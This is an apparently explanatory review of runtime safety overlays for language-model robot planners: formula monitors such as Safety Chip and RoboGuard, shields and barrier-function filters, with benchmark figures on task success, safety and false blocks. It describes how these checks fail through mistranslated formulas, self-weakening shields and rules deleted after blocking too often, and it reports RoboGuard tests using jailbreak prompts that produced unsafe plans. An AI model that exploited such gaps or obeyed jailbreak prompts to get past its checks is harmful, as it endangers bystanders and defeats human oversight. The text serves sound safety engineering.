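Safety Chip tested a Boston Dynamics Spot robot on two fetch-and-carry tasks, with up to ten rules per task. When the rules were only in GPT-4's prompt, the robot reached its goal in 98% of runs but kept all the rules in only 34%. With more than five rules, it never kept them all. With the overlay, it reached its goal in 98% of runs and broke no rules. The safe success rate was therefore between 32% and 34% with the prompt alone, and 98% with the overlay.

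The rules made tasks longer. In one run, the robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf, which normally takes five actions. The overlay intervened four times, and the robot needed 17 actions, including trips to the coffee machine, the television and a statue. Many of the ten rules were arbitrary and unrelated to safety, so the test measured compliance with rules more than protection from harm. The team also ran each task only twice at each setting and assumed that the formulas were correct and the hardware never failed.

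GPT-4 is an old model, but GPT-6 Astra showed the same weakness in the obstacle test described earlier.

The team's simulated tests also show what happens when the formulas are wrong. The tests used household tasks with one to five rules each. One experiment was about the order of visiting rooms and another was about handling objects. In some runs the overlay used GPT-4's translated formulas unchecked, and in others experts checked them first.

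| Test | Rules in the prompt only: success / safety | Overlay, unchecked formulas: success / safety | Overlay, checked formulas: success / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting rooms | 100% / 56% | 76% / 84% | 98% / 100% |
| Handling objects | 100% / 56% | 88% / 94% | 98% / 100% |
| Spot robot | 98% / 34% | not tested | 98% / 100% |

Here "safety" is the share of runs in which the robot kept every rule as the experts intended it. In the room test, translation errors lowered task success by 22 percentage points and safety by 16. The tasks, the planner and the intended rules were the same in both sets of runs, so these losses came from the check, not the rules. They also show that a less safe overlay is not necessarily more permissive, since a wrong formula can forbid the route to the goal and allow the action its author wanted to prevent.

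Clearer English in the prompt did not make the planner reliably safe. When experts rewrote the rules to match the checked formulas, safety went from 56% to 54% in the room test and from 56% to 62% in the object test.

### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

A computer can easily detect a missing bracket, but it cannot tell whether a valid formula means what its author intended. The Safety Chip paper accidentally includes a mistranslated formula among the sample translations in its GPT-4 prompt. The sample sentence is "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A", but the formula beside it forbids the robot to pick up A until it has gone to B. If A is a set of keys and B is the garage, a robot that obeys the formula has to enter the garage without the keys, which the sentence prohibits.

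The translation of another rule in the paper, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", uses "until" where the paper's other ordering rules use "weak until". Because "until" requires the second event to happen, the robot must put the fish away even if nobody asks for pie. An overlay that enforced this formula would prevent the robot from finishing an unrelated task until it had put the fish away. The formula also replaces "fridge" with "freezer".

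Errors like these may be common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules and checks for language-model agents. It cites results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates the description of a planning problem into a formal language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

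These percentages do not apply directly to safety rules. A planning problem describes a whole starting situation and a goal, so translating one allows many more errors than translating a one-line rule. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. But for temporal-logic rules too, the survey reports that models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time and get the meaning right less often. Dantas and colleagues argue that checking a plan against a wrong formula gives false assurance, because "no violation found" looks the same whether or not the formula is right. They rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, usually because only one or two studies support each.

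*SafeMind* leaves each rule in English and has GPT-4 judge whether a sequence of actions breaks it, on the grounds that natural language is too varied to convert reliably into logic. This removes the risk of a mistranslated formula, but GPT-4 can misread a rule or a plan, and may do so differently each time. By contrast, an inspector can read a formula once and know how the overlay will apply it to every later plan.

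### Fitting general rules to a room

Checked formulas work well if an expert knows which objects the robot will meet. In an unfamiliar building, the robot needs rules for people, tools and doorways that nobody listed in advance. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, therefore gave their overlay, RoboGuard, three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. As the robot explores, it builds a map of the objects and regions it finds. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the map and writes temporal-logic formulas that apply the general rules to that place. The overlay converts the formulas into a monitor that checks the robot's plan.

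In one example, the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway. When GPT-4o reasons step by step, it writes that the robot must never drive up to the person, must never inspect the drill, and must leave the doorway after entering it. When it has to answer without reasoning, it writes no rule about the person, so the robot could approach them (a missed hazard), and it bans the doorway completely, so the robot could not pass through (a false block). In a simulated office building, removing the reasoning step raised the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe plan from 4.3% to 12.8%.

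Even in the better answer, GPT-4o's formula doesn't match its explanation. According to the explanation, the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but the formula uses F, which only requires the robot to leave eventually. The robot could block the exit for an hour and still satisfy the formula. With X, it would have to leave at the next step.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They used prompts written to get past the planner's own refusals. Unsafe plans went ahead in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Success on safe tasks stayed at 100%.

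The evidence about hazards is much stronger than the evidence about false blocks. Each hazard figure comes from 210 trials, but the false-block figure comes from only ten safe behaviours, which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. If these count as ten independent trials, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The overlay also had few chances to block a safe task wrongly, since none required the robot to do anything resembling a hazard, such as handing a drill to a person.

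RoboGuard guarantees that any plan it approves will satisfy the formulas, but the guarantee does not cover errors in the formulas or the map. When the team told the robot to find a person and collide with them, the map was empty at first, so there was no rule about people and the overlay let the robot explore. The rule appeared only after the robot had detected someone and added them to the map. That was early enough in the experiment, but a person the robot's camera never detected would have no protection.

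### Rules learned from failed attempts

A language model can also write rules based on the planner's failures. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), one model chooses actions, and a second reviews complete attempts and writes rules of the form G(*s* → X *a*), meaning that whenever condition *s* holds, the next action must satisfy *a*. For example, if an agent in the game Minecraft already has a wooden pickaxe, its next action must not be to make another one.

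On 100 simulated household tasks, the rules raised completion from 47% to 72%. In Minecraft, they cut the share of failed actions from 23% to 4.5%. The rules mostly prevented wasted effort and actions the simulator would have rejected, such as soaking a rag before turning on the tap, so these results provide little evidence about preventing harm.

The household comparison is also biased towards the new system. The team ran the reviewing model up to twice on failed tasks, which gave those tasks extra attempts. If each retry had a 27% chance of success without any new rules, two retries would account for the whole gain. Luck on that scale is unlikely because the models ran at a low randomness setting, but a baseline with the same number of retries would have shown how much of the gain came from the retries alone.

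LogicGuard handles false blocks by deleting any rule that blocks the planner too many times, so its rules are not hard constraints. This is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, but it would be dangerous for a rule about a person's safety, because a planner that kept proposing the same hazardous action would eventually be free to carry it out.

### How false blocks add up

A false-block rate that sounds small can ruin a long task. Let *f* be the probability that the overlay wrongly blocks a safe step, let *r* be the probability that the planner recovers from a block and carries on, and let *n* be the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the probability that false blocks do not end the task is:

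(1 − *f*(1 − *r*))^*n*

Suppose the overlay wrongly blocks 1% of safe steps, and every block ends the task. The probability that no false block ends a 50-step task is then 0.99^50, or 0.605. If the planner recovers from half of the blocks, the probability is 0.995^50, or 0.778. A kitchen arm that would otherwise succeed 70% of the time would succeed 42% of the time in the first case and 54% in the second. If the planner never recovers, the overlay can wrongly block only about one safe step in 1,000 to keep losses from false blocks below 5%.

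This problem is hard to see in short tests. At the same 1% rate, a five-step task has a 0.951 probability of avoiding a false block. The tasks in SafeAgentBench average about five steps, and AgentSpec's hand-written rules reduced success on the safe ones by about 7% in relative terms. If false blocks caused that whole loss, the false-block rate was about 1.5% per step, and a 50-step task would have a 0.46 probability of avoiding one. This is a rough projection, given the doubts about the two success rates, but it suggests that rules that cause a small loss on short tasks may cause a larger one on long tasks.

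Every new rule adds its own false blocks. Ten rules that each wrongly block one safe step in 1,000, at different moments, together block about 1% of safe steps. Someone who tests an eleventh rule alone may see almost no effect.

Precision depends on how common hazards are, so it can also be much higher in a test than in a home. In the o1 experiment, about 71% of the blocks were justified, but a large share of the test cases were hazardous. Suppose a robot with the same rules received 1,000 instructions, of which only ten were hazardous. It would stop about ten hazardous tasks and, at the 39% false-block rate estimated above, about 387 safe ones. Only one block in 40 would be justified.

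The assumption that steps are independent is often wrong. False blocks tend to cluster, because a faulty rule affects every task that involves the same object or action. Suppose 50 steps are wrongly blocked across 100 tasks of 50 steps each. If the blocks fall at random, they hit about 39 tasks. If a ban on pouring causes all of them, and each affected task involves pouring five times, they hit only ten. Fewer tasks fail, but the same ten fail every time. Recovery is also harder, because the rule will block the same pour if the planner proposes it again.

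## Blocking unsafe choices with a shield

The monitor for the coffee machine blocks an action only if that action would itself break the rule. This can be too late for a robot that needs room to brake. A robot rolling towards a glass door may not have broken a rule yet, even though every available action ends in a collision. A shield computes in advance which states make a violation unavoidable, and blocks the actions that could lead to them.

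### Building a shield step by step

The calculation has four steps:

1. Model the environment by listing its states, the actions available in each state, and every state that each action might lead to.
2. Mark the unsafe states, such as collisions, and remove them.
3. Remove any state in which every action might lead to a state already removed. Repeat until a full pass removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all remain.

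Let W₀ be the set of states that are not unsafe, and let Wₖ₊₁ contain each state in Wₖ that has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in Wₖ. If the model has a finite number of states, the sets eventually stop shrinking, and researchers call the final set the *winning region*. They call the calculation a *safety game* because it treats the environment as an opponent that picks the worst possible outcome of each action the robot takes. The robot wins if it can avoid the unsafe states forever.

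Suppose a robot has to park at a charger in cell 4 of a five-cell corridor, and there is a glass door in cell 5. The robot cannot reverse. At each step it either drives or stops. Driving takes it forward one cell and leaves it moving. If it is moving when it chooses to stop, it slides forward one more cell before coming to rest.

| Robot's state | If it drives | If it stops | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
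| At rest in cell 1 | Moving in cell 2 | At rest in cell 1 | Both |
| At rest in cell 2 | Moving in cell 3 | At rest in cell 2 | Both |
| Moving in cell 2 | Moving in cell 3 | At rest in cell 3 | Both |
| At rest in cell 3 | Moving in cell 4 | At rest in cell 3 | Stop |
| Moving in cell 3 | Moving in cell 4 | At rest in cell 4 | Stop |
| At rest in cell 4 | Collision | At rest in cell 4 | Stop |
| Moving in cell 4 | Collision | Collision | None |

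The first pass removes "moving in cell 4" because the robot, though not yet touching the door, will hit it whether it drives or stops. In the next pass, every remaining state has a safe action, so the calculation ends. The shield then blocks driving in cells 3 and 4. A simple rule against driving into the door would apply only in cell 4, where a moving robot can no longer stop in time.

Sometimes the calculation needs more passes. If the floor in cell 3 is so wet that the brakes never work there, a robot moving in cell 3 will be moving in cell 4 one step later, whatever it does. The second pass therefore also removes "moving in cell 3", and the shield has to block driving in cell 2.

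### Permissive shields and pessimistic models

A robot that starts in the winning region and takes only allowed actions never leaves it, so it never reaches an unsafe state, whatever its planner proposes. Under its rule and model, the shield blocks only actions that could lead to a state from which, in the worst case, the robot could not prevent a violation. It therefore never interferes with a planner that already avoids that risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) starts from these two guarantees, which the classical shield provides when a rule tolerates no risk. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action.)

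This guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the corridor is dry and the brakes always work, but the engineer, unsure of this, adds a possible brake failure in cell 3 to the model. The calculation ignores how likely the failure is, so "moving in cell 3" counts as lost. The robot can park at the charger only by entering cell 3 moving and then stopping, so it can no longer do its job. The rule permits the task and the planner could complete it, so only the check prevents it.

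Including outcomes that never happen in a shield's model is safer than leaving out ones that can, because a missing outcome may cause the shield to miss a hazard. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that if a rule only lists states to avoid, a shield built from a model with extra outcomes is safe, provided the model also includes every outcome that can really occur. An engineer in doubt therefore has good reason to add outcomes, although each addition can make the shield block more safe actions.

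A shield that only avoids hazards can also leave a robot stranded. In the corridor, a robot moving in cell 2 may stop, which brings it to rest in cell 3. It is safe there, but it has no room to start and brake again, so it can never reach the charger. Carr and colleagues therefore also remove states from which the robot is not certain to reach its goal eventually. The robot would then have to keep driving through cell 2. This kind of shield needs a model that lists the possible outcomes exactly, because including a way out of cell 3 that doesn't exist would hide the dead end. Even with this shield, a planner could wait in cell 1 indefinitely and never go to the charger.

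Real environments have far more states than a corridor. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that builds shields from a reduced model containing only the features that matter to the rule. A collision rule, for example, needs the robot's position but not the contents of its basket. The tool can also treat other moving agents as opponents. In one test, an adversary patrolled a fixed route, but the shield guarded against the worst it could do. Despite this caution, an agent trained with the shield soon learned to reach its goal and avoid the adversary, while an unshielded agent kept getting caught. The tool still lists every state of the reduced model individually, which limits it to fairly small problems.

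### Allowing a little risk

A classical shield blocks any action that might lead to a lost state, however small the probability. On a slippery floor, that could rule out almost every movement. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare the risk of each action with that of the safest one. An action's risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if

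δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any action in that state)

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A higher δ makes the shield stricter. If three actions have risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, the thresholds work as follows:

| δ | Risks of the allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| 0.1 or lower | 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 |

At δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the robot always has at least one allowed action. But this relative limit can be too loose in a dangerous state, allowing an action with a risk of 0.60 if the lowest risk is 0.30. It can also be too strict in a safe state, blocking an action with a risk of one in a million if the lowest risk is zero. Pranger and Könighofer instead use an absolute limit, such as 0.05, and allow only the least risky actions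 when no action meets it.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and loses if a ghost catches it, so every win is a safe success. In the smallest maze, which had one ghost, a planner learning the game won 4% of its games without the shield and 84% with it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the win rate rose only from 1% to 7%, and in the largest, with four, it stayed at zero. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, so the ghosts could surround the player before the shield blocked any move. Looking further would have taken a lot of computation. The maze shown in the paper has about 10¹² states in the reduced model, and the shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute.

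The team also proposes weakening the shield when the robot stops making progress. The shield lowers δ slightly, which may allow more actions, and restores the old value once progress resumes. In the example above, lowering δ from 0.6 to 0.5 would allow the action with a risk of 0.02. The shield doesn't need to recalculate the risks because it already has them in a table.

Weakening the shield makes sense if it was overcautious. But if the robot stopped because the only way forward is dangerous, weakening has the same flaw as LogicGuard's deletion of rules that block too often. The shield blocks nothing when δ is zero. The team used weakening in its tests but reports no results without it, so its effect on wins and hazards is unknown.

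### How small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose that at every step a robot can choose between a shortcut with a 1% chance of a collision and a slower route with none. The shield rates the shortcut at 1% every time because the calculation assumes the robot will behave as safely as possible afterwards. A robot that takes the shortcut at every step of a 50-step episode has a 39.5% chance of a collision (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

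Lowering the limit on each step would block some actions unnecessarily. To keep the total risk below 5% over 50 steps, the limit would have to be about 0.1% per step, and the shield would block every shortcut with a 1% risk. Yet a robot that took only five of these shortcuts would have a total risk of 4.9%. To allow five shortcuts and block the sixth, the shield has to keep track of the risks already taken.

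Heck and colleagues limit the total risk over a whole episode and prove that no shield can enforce this limit perfectly. To adapt their proof, suppose a lift takes a robot to one of two floors, each with a 50% chance. Each floor has a safe route and a short route that always ends in a collision, and the rule allows a total collision probability of at most 50%. A planner complies if it takes the short route on only one floor, but not if it takes it on both, because it then always crashes.

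Suppose the robot arrives on the first floor and proposes the short route. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the planner would have done on the second floor, which the shield cannot observe. Allowing the short route on both floors lets some planners exceed the limit, while blocking it on either floor interferes with a planner that complies. The same problem arises for any limit above zero and below one.

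Heck and colleagues first describe two shields that each give up one of the guarantees. Both keep a running total of how the planner's choices compare with a reference. For the *optimistic* shield, the total is

Σ Pr(reaching this point) × (risk of the choice − lowest available risk)

and the shield starts blocking once this exceeds the difference between the limit and the lowest risk possible at the start. This never blocks a compliant planner, but the total risk may exceed the limit, because the sum leaves out whatever the planner would have done on other paths. The *pessimistic* shield counts those other paths as if the planner would take the most dangerous actions there. It guarantees the limit, but in the team's tests it was overly conservative.

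In one example, the risk limit is 0.2 and the lowest possible risk is 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1. The planner proposes a choice that adds 0.045 to the total. The optimistic shield allows it because the increase is within that margin. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the choice is only 0.0405 safer than the worst case, and this shield requires a difference of at least 0.071.

Their better solution is to decide in advance where the robot may take risks. The method starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of past decisions, each stored with the history that led to it. It approves a decision only if the worst combination of approved decisions, including the new one, stays within the limit. If the log begins with the short route on the first floor, the shield approves that route and later refuses the short route on the second floor. Reversing the log would give the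 opposite result, so an unimportant risk early in the log can use up the allowance for an important one.

A version without a log learns from the robot's own proposals, but it updates only between episodes because updating during an episode would break the guarantee. The shield would approve the short route on the first floor for a robot there, and the short route on the second floor for a robot there, since neither update would include the other.

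#### Results for greedy, timid and random agents

The team tested the shields on four simulated problems with three kinds of agent. The greedy agent ignored safety, the timid agent had learned to prefer safe choices, and the random agent chose among the available actions with equal probability. The table shows the results for a drone that delivers packages among obstacles and other drones, with a 20% limit on the total risk. Each cell gives the probability of a crash, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The additive shield allows any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest.

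| Agent | No shield | Classical shield | Additive shield | Guaranteed shield, built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 24.0% / 100% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Timid | 1.4% / 100% | 0% / 55.4% | 1.4% / 100% | 1.1% / 85.5% |
| Random | 96.2% / 100% | 0% / 72.2% | 5.2% / 83.9% | 0% / 72.2% |

With the greedy agent, the additive shield blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. The guaranteed shield kept the agent at the limit while allowing about three times as many actions as the classical shield. Those extra actions came with a 20% chance of a crash, compared with none under the classical shield, so the guaranteed shield is an improvement only for someone who accepts that risk.

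The timid agent was well within the limit without any shield, yet the guaranteed shield still blocked about one in seven of its actions, probably because the log did not contain all the histories the agent encountered. The log gave no advantage with the random agent, perhaps because it rarely repeats a history. A variant that considers only the current state, and so can apply an approval more widely, allowed 81.2% of the random agent's actions with a 2.7% risk.

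The timid and random agents also stayed within the limit under the additive shield, which allowed more of their actions. But this shield does not guarantee that agents stay within the limit. In a power-management problem, the greedy agent using it had a 47.9% risk with the limit set at 1%. The classical shield could be extremely restrictive, allowing only 2% of the greedy agent's actions in a narrow corridor with slippery cells.

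These percentages measure permissiveness, and Heck and colleagues do not report how often the drones delivered their packages. A shield could allow 85% of actions and still block the one needed to complete the task. The guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model being correct.

### When a shield costs the task

Carr and colleagues tested a simulated rover that had to cross a six-by-six grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. Its battery held eight units, every move used some, and it could recharge only at certain stations. The rover had only noisy information about its position and battery, so the shield tracked every state the rover might be in and allowed an action only if it was safe in all of them.

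Whenever the rover was about to go too far from a charging station, the shield sent it back to recharge. The shielded rover could need several attempts before its movements happened to take it far enough to reach the goal. An unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery. It performed better in very short episodes, where the shielded rover never reached the goal. The difference shrank as the time limit grew, because the shielded rover had more chances to succeed.

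An unshielded rover's run counts as a safe success even if the battery lasted only by luck. In short episodes, the shield could therefore lower even the safe success rate while preventing every battery failure. Most of this loss comes from combining a zero-risk rule with a deadline, although better sensors would shorten the list of possible states and might let the shield block fewer actions.

The effect was very different in a maze of traps. An agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. A crash ended the attempt in that maze, so each move the shield blocked gave the agent more time to find the exit.

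### The same rule with a better shield

Some of the lost successes come from the shield's design. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compared two shields for robots that share a grid, cannot communicate, and see only the cells around them. Two robots must never occupy the same cell. Because a robot cannot tell exactly where the others are or what they will do next, it needs a set of moves that is safe whatever the others choose from their own sets.

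The conservative shield allows only moves that are safe in every situation the robots might be in, and often the only such move is to stay put. The permissive shield prepares a separate set of moves for each combination of observations, so the moves have to be safe only in the situations that fit those observations.

On a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, two robots that chose at random among the available moves had these results:

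| Shield | How far each robot sees | Collision | Both reach their targets | No safe move to offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.7% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Conservative | 2 cells | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Permissive | Own cell only | 0% | 29.5% | 32.5% |

With a view of two cells, the rule, the grid and the robots' method of choosing moves were the same under both shields, so the gap of 88 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in the check.

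The permissive shield worked better when the robots had a wider view. With a view of one cell, all three robots reached their targets in only 25.6% of runs, and the shield had no safe move available in 41.4%. Widening the view to two cells raised the success rate to 53.3% and cut the share with no safe move to 2.2%. A real robot would need a fallback for when no safe move is available, and standing still might not work, because another robot could move into its cell.

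Random robots collide often, which makes the benefit of a shield look larger than it would be for a competent planner. Yang and Yoshida also used trained planners in a smaller test on a three-by-three grid. With the permissive shield, success was again high and there were no collisions. With the conservative shield, trained planners did only slightly better than random ones, so training could not make up for the shield's excessive caution.

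### Learning the model during use

All these shields need a model in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that starts with a list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The robot counts the outcomes of each action and uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from these ranges.

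If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. The agent then collects no more data about the action, so the range stays wide and the block may become permanent even if the action is harmless. To avoid this, the team made the agent ignore the shield and choose at random in 5% of its training steps, so the shield is not a hard constraint during training.

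In one test, an agent earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The final planner had these results:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Known probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |

The known-model shield removed almost all the hazards but reduced the reward by about a third. When the shield had to learn the probabilities, the remaining reward fell by more than half and safety hardly changed. The environment and the 5% risk threshold were the same in both cases, so this second loss came from incomplete information.

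These shields calculated the risk over the next 100 steps. Changing that distance for the learned shield shows a clear trade-off:

| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At 50 steps, the learned shield earned almost as much as the known-model shield, but with about three times as many unsafe episodes.

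A short lookahead can also miss a hazard. In another test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. At 100 steps or more, none were, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Most of the danger probably appeared near the end of the road, although the paper describes it as present at every step. If the risk were even, it would reach about 32% within 75 steps, far above the 5% threshold, and a 75-step lookahead would have detected it.

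A more cautious shield did not always reduce hazards. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the agent found an imperfect route early. It flew that route often, so the route's risk estimate became precise, while rarely used routes kept wide ranges of estimated risk and looked worse. According to Brorholt and colleagues, the cautious shield then kept the agent on the imperfect route even though a safer one may have existed. The timing of updates fits this explanation. The final planner was unsafe in 7.0% of episodes when the shield updated every 2,000 episodes, and in 12.9% when it updated every 250, before the agent had tried many alternatives.

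## Correcting continuous movements with a safety filter

A shield chooses from a list of actions, but the command to a robot arm is usually a velocity, which can have any direction and any speed up to a maximum. A safety filter for such commands uses a formula instead of a table of allowed actions. Most of these filters rely on a *control barrier function*, a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative once the robot has broken the rule. For the kitchen arm, *h* can be the gripper's distance from the wine bottle minus the required clearance of 12 centimetres. When the gripper is 52 centimetres from the bottle, *h* is 40 centimetres.

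### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The filter doesn't wait for *h* to reach zero. It limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit gets tighter as the gripper gets closer:

dh/dt ≥ −α*h*

Here α is a positive number called the gain. If the gripper moves straight towards the bottle at speed *v*, then *h* falls at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. Suppose the planner keeps proposing 1 m/s, starting with a margin of 0.4 metres:

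| Gain α (per second) | Permitted speed at 0.4 m | Time until 5 cm of margin is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 m/s | 4.2 s |
| 1 | 0.4 m/s | 2.1 s |
| 2 | 0.8 m/s | 1.0 s |

Without the filter, the same movement would take 0.35 seconds. At the highest permitted speed, the margin after *t* seconds is 0.4e^(−α*t*), which never reaches zero. The rule is therefore safe, but with a low gain the movement can take up much of an episode's time limit, especially if the mug is close to the edge of the forbidden zone.

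A high gain can let the arm approach too fast to stop in time, because the condition assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. At a gain of 2, the arm is allowed to approach at 0.8 m/s with 0.4 metres left. If it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 0.64 metres to stop. At a gain of 1, it would need 0.16 metres. A shield can include braking in its model, and a barrier function can account for it if *h* depends on speed as well as position. However, the filters for robot arms described below mostly use position alone.

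Real controllers also check at intervals. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, use a version of the condition for this case:

*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

With γ = 0.9, each step must leave at least a tenth of the current margin. AEGIS, the overlay for robot arms, uses a gain of 10 and runs 20 times a second, so one step can use up half the margin. At 20 steps a second, a gain above 20 could let the gripper cross the limit before the next check.

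### The closest permitted action

Many velocities meet the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the planner's proposal. If *u*ₚ is the proposed velocity, it solves:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to ∇*h* · *u* ≥ −α*h*

The gradient ∇*h* points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest, here directly away from the bottle. With one fixed obstacle, the answer is

*u* = *u*ₚ + max(0, (−α*h* − ∇*h* · *u*ₚ) / ‖∇*h*‖²) ∇*h*

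If the proposal already meets the condition, the maximum is zero and the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough velocity away from the obstacle to meet it. This operation is called *action projection*.

Suppose the gain is 1, the margin is 0.1 metres, and the planner proposes 0.3 m/s towards the bottle and 0.2 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the approach to 0.1 m/s and keeps the sideways movement, so the gripper slides past the bottle. Each additional obstacle or protected part of the arm adds one condition, and a numerical solver then finds the velocity closest to the proposed one that meets them all.

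### Deadlock

Now the bottle is exactly between the gripper and the mug, and the planner proposes moving straight ahead at 0.3 m/s. The filter slows the gripper as the margin shrinks and, at the limit, permits no forward movement.

Going round the bottle would solve the problem, but the filter makes the smallest correction, which is to stand still. Standing still differs from the proposal by 0.3 m/s, while moving sideways at 0.1 m/s differs by √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32 m/s. If the planner keeps making the same proposal, the arm stays still until time runs out.

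The shape of the obstacle determines how often this happens. If the planner always heads straight for the goal, a gripper that is slightly off-centre in front of a round bottle will slide further off-centre and get past. In front of a flat box, it will slide back towards the point opposite the goal and get stuck there. English and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rectangular obstacle and note that filters that correct one action at a time can cause long detours as well as deadlocks.

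Under the classification used earlier, the planner's response causes the deadlock. The rule permits the detour and the filter would approve every step of it, but the planner never proposes it. The filter's design still matters, because a filter that looked further ahead could steer the robot around the obstacle in time.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure such stalls with a filter that is learned from images and brakes whenever it refuses an action. They count the episodes that end after 60 actions without reaching the goal or making contact. To rule out unreachable goals as the cause, they include only the 109 of 150 episodes in which the start and the goal lie on the same side of an obstacle.

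### AEGIS on cluttered tables

A robot that sees only images must locate an obstacle before it can use a barrier function. In AEGIS, the vision-language model names the obstacle, a detector finds it in the camera image, and depth measurements turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space. The system discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre as likely errors, then fits the smallest ellipsoid around the main cluster of remaining points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and *h* is the distance between the two.

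Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with the π0.5 model in two settings, one where the arm could only shift its gripper and one where it could also rotate it.

| Setting | Collision-free: π0.5 alone | Collision-free: with AEGIS | Task success: π0.5 alone | Task success: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Full movement | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

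Collision avoidance and task success can rise together in these cluttered scenes because a collision often ruins the task. In one scene with full results for the shifting-only setting, π0.5 alone hit the obstacle in all 50 episodes and never completed the task. With AEGIS, it avoided a collision in 78% of episodes and completed the task in 74%.

However, preventing collisions only partly explains the improvement in task success. In another scene, task success rose from 6% to 92% with AEGIS, although 68% of the episodes still contained a collision. At least 60% of the episodes were therefore unsafe successes. A likely reason for the improvement is that the remaining collisions were gentler, since the benchmark counts any displacement of the obstacle above 1 millimetre as a collision.

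A later experiment on the same benchmark supports this. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) built a filter that guards the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. The median distance that collisions moved the obstacle was 148 millimetres without a filter and 33 millimetres for the collisions that still occurred with it. The smaller displacement makes a bottle less likely to end up lying in front of the mug.

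#### What happened to the failures

Hu and colleagues report collisions and task success separately, so their averages do not give the safe success rate. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran AEGIS again on all 32 scenes, with a different model to name the obstacle, and recorded the overlap. The four outcomes follow from the reported rates:

| Share of 1,600 episodes | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Filter for gripper, wrist and forearm |
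|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 15.1% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Unsafe success | 44.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Unsafe failure | 38.5% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Safe failure | 1.5% | 19.5% | 21.9% |
| *All task successes* | *60.0%* | *64.9%* | *61.6%* |

Task success rose by about five percentage points with AEGIS here, half the gain Hu's team found with full movement. Although this overall gain was modest, safe success more than tripled. Safe failures also rose, from almost none to about one episode in five, so the filters often protected the obstacle without the task being completed.

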